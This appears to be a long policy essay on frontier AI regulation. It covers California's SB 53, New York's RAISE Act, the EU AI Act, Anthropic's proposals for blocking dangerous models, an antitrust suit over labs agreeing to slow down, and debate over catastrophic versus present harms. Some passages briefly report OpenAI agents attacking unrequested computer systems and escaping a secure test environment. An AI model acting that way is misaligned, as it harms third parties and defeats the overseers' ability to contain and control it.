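The frontier laws of California and New York put most of their duties on perhaps half a dozen companies, all of them rich. The European Union's law also covers some fairly small developers. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but in 2026 Anthropic proposed that American law should let the government block dangerous models.

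### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

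Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

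The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties but face no fines for violating them, although employees can sue them for retaliation.

The law's requirements are light in other ways too. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final version does not require them. Losing control of a model generally counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

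New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, it uses California's two tests and most of California's duties, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment cut both maximums to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version also dropped third-party audits, MultiState reports.

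A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a statement naming its main owners and pays a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement somewhat resembles a license, though the state does not have to judge the model before accepting the statement. The law requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify the basis for calculating them. If six developers split a $6 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which is trivial for Google and 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

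Developers don't have to publish how much computing power they use, so any list of covered firms is partly guesswork. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly large frontier developers. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test and probably train models large enough to qualify.

Congress has not overridden these laws, but it might. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Justice Department also has a task force that targets California's AI laws, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

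### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception.

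The law has no revenue test. Its preamble says that small companies should have simpler ways to comply, but a start-up that trains a large enough model still has the heavier duties. These duties cover all the companies named above, and probably the French developer Mistral.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
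| Revenue that triggers them | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

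A rough calculation shows how much the lower threshold matters. In training, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million. A run at the European threshold would cost $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. (Failed runs, data and salaries come on top.)

Europe's maximum fine is also harsher on small firms. A developer with €50 million in revenue could be fined €15 million, which is 30 percent of its annual sales, while Google's parent, Alphabet, could be fined at most 3 percent. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the smaller developer would probably pay much less than the maximum, but its investors cannot be sure of that.

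### What does compliance cost?

Critics who say that only rich companies can afford safety rules seldom give a figure. Suppose a developer needs 20 employees, at $400,000 each, to write the framework, assess risks and file reports. That would cost $8 million a year, or 1.6 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. For Anthropic, which had annualized revenue of $30 billion in early 2026, it would be about 0.03 percent. The smaller company would pay sixty times as much relative to its revenue, but 1.6 percent is unlikely to drive it out of the market. By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

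The leading labs' extra costs are probably lower than this, because they already had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. A newcomer has to create one, though it can copy a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has put a sample framework in the public domain, based mainly on the EU's code of practice (METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025)). A template reduces the cost of drafting a framework but not the cost of running the tests.

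California's fines are so low that they may do little to make an unwilling company comply. Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every 80 seconds.

The European numbers are more worrying for small developers. If a lab that spent $14 million on computing power for its largest model had to hire the same 20 people, their salaries would come to more than half that amount. The claim that safety rules entrench large firms is therefore more plausible for the EU AI Act than for SB 53, although US critics usually make it about American proposals.

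### Where the thresholds go wrong

A fixed computing threshold gets cheaper to reach. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $35 million after four years. California's revenue test would still exempt most of the start-ups that could then afford one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of companies to cover among California's early decisions (Singer et al., 2026).

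The revenue test counts all revenue, so a carmaker that trained one very large model would be a large frontier developer, while a lab with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell would not. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab, so the minority stakes that help large technology companies avoid merger review could also keep a start-up they fund below the threshold.

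In a July 2025 proposal, also for Carnegie, Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the computing threshold with one based on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. They thought this would cover five to ten American firms. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.) They argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at programming and mathematics in 2024, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is also hard to count, because developers restart failed runs and use one model to generate training data for another. A company could choose whichever method of counting kept it below the threshold.

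A spending test would harm competition less, because a start-up that found a cheap way to match the leaders would stay exempt. But that exemption could also leave a dangerous model outside the law. California's legislature accepted a similar gap in SB 53, which says that smaller companies' models might one day need another law.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training as well as for later changes, so if a start-up fine-tunes a huge open-weight model, giving it a little further training for its own purposes, the result could itself be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that developer has used, which seems to leave the start-up out. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing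 power. Both approaches protect small firms, but they could also let someone with little computing power strip the safeguards from an open model without taking on any of these duties.

Small firms can also take on duties through contracts. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expects that most companies will not be regulated directly but will notice the law when customers vet them as suppliers. A bank might ask a five-person software company for the same risk assessment it gets from Microsoft. If the software runs on a covered model, the supplier can forward the model developer's published documents, but it would have to produce its own evidence about anything it changed.

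A new California scheme for state-approved auditors may add to this pressure. The audits are voluntary, but Moses notes that a court may consider one if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI. Customers may start to prefer audited suppliers, much as websites preferred well-known vendors after Europe's privacy law.

### From publishing plans to blocking models

A developer that breaks a disclosure rule pays a fine and keeps selling, but if a government blocks its model, it loses all the revenue the model would have earned, and the model may be out of date before the dispute ends. The European Commission can already restrict a model or order its withdrawal after release, but no American state requires a frontier model to meet a safety standard before release. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules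 can.

Dario Amodei used to take a similar view, but in June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous frontier models could be in cyberattacks. He called for qualified outside organizations to test powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

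The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue test counts only AI revenue, so it would exclude the carmaker, while the spending test would include the lab with rich investors and no product. Covered developers would publish a risk report every six months and give an outside evaluator access to their best models. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, so they would be much more serious for Google than California's are. Anthropic left open whether an agency could block a model on its own authority or would have to go to court.

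The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker. It set a high threshold for intervention and would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would keep costs down for smaller developers but give the public less protection. The draft would also have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Anthropic had opposed this in its framework unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. In December Amodei conceded that this part was too broad and said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, according to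 *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

By then he had asked for more. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies should assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations should test frontier models, and the government should be able to block a model's release, training or internal use.
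- Outside evaluators should work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit should prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger new model can help build its successors.
- The law should moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

Amodei said that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

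These proposals would affect competition differently. Embedded evaluators are mostly a fixed cost, which a large firm can bear more easily. A waiting period would hold back the leaders more, since they have the models most useful for AI research and their rivals could use the time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a waiting period.

### Could open-weight developers comply?

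Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing. He says Amodei's rules would crush ten-person start-ups and suppress open models, leaving customers to rent models from firms like Anthropic. He doesn't estimate what testing would cost. Under Anthropic's published thresholds, a ten-person start-up would almost never need testing, and the open-weight developers large enough to need it, such as Meta, can pay for it.

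A better objection is that an open-weight developer might pay for the tests and still be unable to pass them. OpenAI can monitor its users, close accounts and quickly add filters. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Evaluators would therefore have to judge an open model largely by what it can do without safeguards, so it could fail tests that an equally capable closed model passes because of its safeguards.

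A ban on open models with dangerous cyber capabilities could also harm competition well beyond hacking. A model that writes excellent software is usually good at finding flaws in it, so the ban could remove the closed labs' cheapest rivals from programming, the labs' best market.

Safety advocates can reply that the rule burdens open models more because they pose a greater risk. Nobody can recall an open model, so testing is only effective before release. Weaker open models would remain legal, and a developer could remove dangerous material from the training data. This is a reasonable case for testing open models first, but the rule could still harm competition, and regulators would have to decide how much danger justifies losing a competitor.

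Current state laws mostly avoid the problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat publishing a model's weights as an ordinary release, and their security provisions cover only unreleased weights. The EU exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission ordered the recall of an open model, the developer could take down its own copy but not the copies people had already downloaded. California may face the same difficulty, since Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on kill switches.

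### Three firms under the same rules

The table covers Google, a start-up that sells a legal assistant built on Claude, and an imaginary open-weight lab. The lab has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $200 million a year and spends $600 million on research and development.

| | Google | Legal start-up | Open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All duties | None | Short model reports, incident reports and staff protections, without fines |
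| RAISE Act | All duties, plus a filing and a share of costs | None | Short model reports and incident reports, without fines |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | All duties | None, unless it substantially retrains a model | All duties for models with systemic risk |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | All duties, and its models could be blocked | None | None |

The start-up's main worry is that regulation could affect its supplier. If regulators blocked the next version of Claude, the start-up could keep using the current version or switch to another company's model, but it might have promised customers the new version's improvements.

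The open-weight lab would do better under Anthropic's framework than under existing European law until its AI revenue passed $500 million. It would then be a more serious competitor to the closed labs, and for the first time it would have to convince an evaluator that its model was safe to release, even though anyone who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards.

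## Should rival AI labs be allowed to agree to slow down?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Europe impose duties on each developer separately. In 2026 several leading labs also wanted the freedom to agree with each other on how fast to improve their models. Competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break antitrust law, so critics who had accused the labs of seeking barriers to entry could now accuse them of wanting to form a cartel.

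### From an open letter to a lawsuit

The dispute grew out of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories wrote that the labs were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories wanted governments to solve the problem.

On September 12 Amodei proposed that the companies solve part of the problem themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He called for outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, and Anthropic immediately agreed to accept them. Companies in democratic countries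 would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew that an agreement among companies raised legal problems, and wrote that the government did not have to join the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

His competitors responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris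 Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The Trump administration was hostile, but its members gave reasons that are hard to reconcile. President Trump asked why the companies would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said they wanted it because it would protect them from challengers. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

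Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. It describes the exemption they wanted as broad, but Amodei did not describe his that way.

The idea had some support in Congress before Amodei's essay made it famous. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often attacks large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Congress had not enacted one by September 18, when the labs' customers sued.

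### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the case in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, not the secret emails that antitrust plaintiffs usually hope to find. They say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal in public. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the labs knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

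The plaintiffs object only to an agreement between the labs that the government has not authorized. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not accuse the labs of faking their concern about safety. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies control its safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

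The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Altman's clearest commitment was to let evaluators into OpenAI, which does not by itself delay a model. Saying that the industry should slow down is also different from promising a competitor to do so. The companies' joint work before September could matter much more if it dealt with the speed of development.

The alleged harm is also unusual. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves less than it would have under competition. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, a customer would lose $24 a year, and triple damages would be $72, or $720 million for ten million customers. But calculating the loss requires an estimate of how good the models would have been without the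 slowdown, and the plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet reached products on sale. Google and Anthropic took turns at the top of the rankings in October and November, which does not look like a slowdown, although the companies had begun work on those models months earlier.

The case is at an early stage. When Levine updated his account on October 3, the companies had not yet responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class of subscribers. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23.

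### How antitrust law treats a promise to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." A court considering a slowdown would first look for an agreement between separate companies. If each lab decided independently to slow down, Section 1 would not apply, however similar their decisions were.

If there was an agreement, the court would decide how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some kinds of agreement are so rarely beneficial that courts treat them as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks they could do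 so with a coordinated pause, because it is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. The labs might find some hope in the same decision, because the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football. It did so because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some things, though the league still lost. AI labs would have trouble using this argument because they can build models without any agreement.

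An agreement between labs to slow down might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition was good, and the Court refused to reconsider that decision for individual industries. It added that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law.

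The labs' main argument for a pact, that competition makes them careless, has the same form as the engineers' argument. A better defense would be that working together improves competition. A shared test for bioweapons risk, for example, could help customers compare models. But that would justify the test more easily than it would justify delaying a model that failed it. Felstead concedes that a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs than to engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. But he doubts this would reassure a company's lawyers, who have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

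### Four ways to pause

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other labs would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. The labs would resume once the developer had dealt with the danger. They could do this voluntarily, under a formal agreement, or through a shared auditor. Felstead compares these options and also considers a legal requirement to stop.

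| Design | Who decides when to stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Each lab for itself | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Uncertain |
| Formal agreement | The labs, on common terms | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by statute | Lawmakers or a regulator | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

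The shared auditor is the hardest design to judge. Suppose OpenAI and Google each have a contract with the same auditor, but not with each other. If Google's model fails a test, OpenAI has to stop work on a similar model that has not failed anything. Felstead thinks the contracts would still work much like an agreement between the labs. In 2000 a federal appeals court found that toymakers had conspired with one another through a similar arrangement. Each had promised Toys "R" Us that it would restrict sales to warehouse clubs if the others did too.

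A formal agreement carries more legal risk. A pause is more likely to hold if the labs promise to stop, notify each other of failures, check that everyone has stopped and penalize anyone who cheats, but those same features would help a plaintiff prove that a pact exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute but also easier to break, so weakening the pact enough to make it much safer legally would also remove much of its value.

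A public promise to slow down if others do is also legally risky. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Safety advocates may find this offer reasonable, but a lawyer could consider it an invitation to collude. The FTC has treated such invitations as illegal even when nobody accepted them.

### Why not stop alone?

The plaintiffs answer that a worried lab can slow down by itself. Safety advocates reply that a lab that did so would fall behind less careful competitors without making the world much safer (a later section examines this theory). In its June essay, Anthropic argued that a lone pause would mostly change which company was in the lead.

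A lab that stopped while its competitors continued could fall far behind. Felstead cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, a lab that stopped for a year would fall three doublings behind, and its competitors' models would handle tasks eight times as long. Customers would probably leave well before the year was over.

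In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to delay some potentially dangerous research on its own when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). This is consistent with the theory that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. But a company that cared more about its market position than about safety would do the same, so the change is weak evidence for either explanation.

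Labs do pause on their own for short periods. In late September, according to Fortune, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. It is easier for a company to pause to fix a recent, embarrassing failure than to give up a year of progress so that safety research can catch up. The safety advocates' answer is therefore fairly convincing for long pauses but much less so for short ones.

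An agreement among the American labs would not cover Chinese developers. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a year-long pause by the four companies named in *Buist*, none of them Chinese, could let Chinese developers catch up or move ahead. Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause included participation by well-resourced labs in several countries, a way to verify that each had stopped, and a decision on who settles disputes.

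### What would the critics do instead?

Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption a ruse, object to letting the labs hold safety talks outside antitrust law. But they accept some cooperation on safety, and they wanted to structure the labs' talks until Washington had better leadership.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thinks Congress should write the rules. In late September, AI executives signed a voluntary "constitution" at the White House that Trump described as "morally" binding. Khan compared it to the promises social media companies made a decade earlier and called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wanted investigations into what the companies knew about their agents' behavior. The FTC had just confirmed a broad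 investigation of several AI companies, but she did not trust it because Ferguson had said the president makes the agency's decisions.

Khan offered railroads, medicines and nuclear power as precedents for regulating dangerous technologies. They support her point that governments can do it, but the 1962 drug law hurt small companies far more than large ones, which is a reason to worry about market power.

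Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He is particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and that an evaluator with an equal salary will depend on the industry's money. He compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He would rather have government oversight with serious penalties, more aggressive FTC enforcement, and companies that are liable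 for the harm their products do.

Karpf's criticism of voluntary evaluators is strong, but he goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he asked for much broader legislation. They disagree more about whether labs should coordinate before the government acts.

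A slowdown could also be profitable for the labs, even if everyone who proposed it was thinking only of safety. Most critics have not spelled out this economic argument. Labs have to keep paying to replace their models. If two labs that each spent $1 billion on a new model twice a year agreed to do so only once a year, each would save $1 billion annually without raising prices.

A pact among the leading labs to slow down would not bind Meta or a Chinese developer, which could use the extra time to catch up. The pact would entrench the leaders only if something else held back the outsiders, such as a costly licensing system or a ban on powerful open models. Ferguson was right to worry more about an exemption combined with new barriers to entry than about either one alone.

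### An exemption or just guidance?

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown for safety reasons. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Only one of the quoted experts seemed open to an exemption. Another said the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation before products reach the market.

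The Chamber chose the experts and did not publish their names, so their views are poor evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think, but their reasons are more useful. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* and opposed letting agencies weigh competition against safety, because agencies would soon be weighing other social goals too. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competitors. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this was not exempt from antitrust law.

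The respondents who wanted guidance mentioned letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could make labs more comfortable sharing test results, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so preventing *Buist* would have required an act of Congress.

The Justice Department and the FTC have also opened a joint inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. According to Felstead, several comments asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI labs. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November, so the agencies had probably not settled the matter by then.

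In 2015 Congress let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it did not allow them to fix prices or divide up markets. A similar law could let AI labs warn each other about a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard while leaving agreements to slow down illegal. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" might mean only such warnings, but limits on the rate of progress would require a much broader exemption.

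### Who would set the limits?

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

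Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would need to show better safeguards before going below it.

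Anthropic replied on December 4, 2026, with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A lab could then make a model much better at hacking, for instance, while staying within a limit on how well it predicts text.

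A numerical limit is easier to verify, but it also makes the antitrust problem more obvious. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on a minimum perplexity, they would be agreeing to limit the quality of their products. If Congress or a regulator set the same limit, each company would only be obeying the law. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though he thought one was unlikely to pass soon. Khan also wants Congress to act, and the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking it to. The labs and their critics agree more on this than one might expect from the argument over the exemption, because limits set by the government would raise much less of an antitrust problem.

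Such limits could still entrench the leaders, depending on what they restrict. If a leading lab's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a challenger's scores 80, a law that lets each developer improve by only 10 points a year would keep the challenger 20 points behind. A ceiling of 110 for everyone would soon stop the leader and let the challenger catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, but any lab that showed adequate safeguards could exceed it, and the labs with the largest safety teams would probably do so first.

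## Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A safety law that entrenched no company could still do harm if legislators spent so long on it that they never addressed discrimination or surveillance. The claim that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Interest in present harms may grow alongside warnings of catastrophe, but the critics could still be right if it would have grown faster without those warnings.

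A finding about voters may also not hold for institutions and officials, whose attention is more limited. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a newspaper has trouble fitting both on its front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, many state legislatures sit for only a few months a year, and a minister can invite only so many people to a meeting.

### The dispute of 2023

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots," by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They wrote that AI's harms were "real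 and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy it, and they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

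The dispute was about blame as well as attention. If a landlord used a program that wrongly rejected Black tenants, Gebru and her co-authors would hold the landlord and the vendor responsible. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" made it easier to forget the people responsible. More newspaper coverage of discrimination would not have settled the disagreement about blame.

Unions joined the dispute in October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, including Amnesty International and the main British and American union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" about remote risks from systems built by the companies that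 wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harms included workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode. They did not dismiss future risks, and said that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing them.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) have since developed labor's side of the argument in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They complain that safety researchers study misuse and rogue AI but give much less attention to automation's effect on jobs. They cite a 21 percent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and they want support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work trains the models. They rely on examples of safety research and do not measure how much of it neglects jobs, so their paper is better evidence of labor's priorities than of crowding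 out.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to spell out how the distraction is supposed to happen. They identified four alleged effects of talk about extinction: it attracts investment to AI companies, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They thought the evidence for most of this was poor. ChatGPT's success, for example, could explain the surge in both investment and worry. Critics are unlikely to see the paper as neutral, because Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but the point about ChatGPT is a good one.

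### Public worry

The best experiments on this question come from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they surveyed 10,800 people between February and June 2024, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

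In three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

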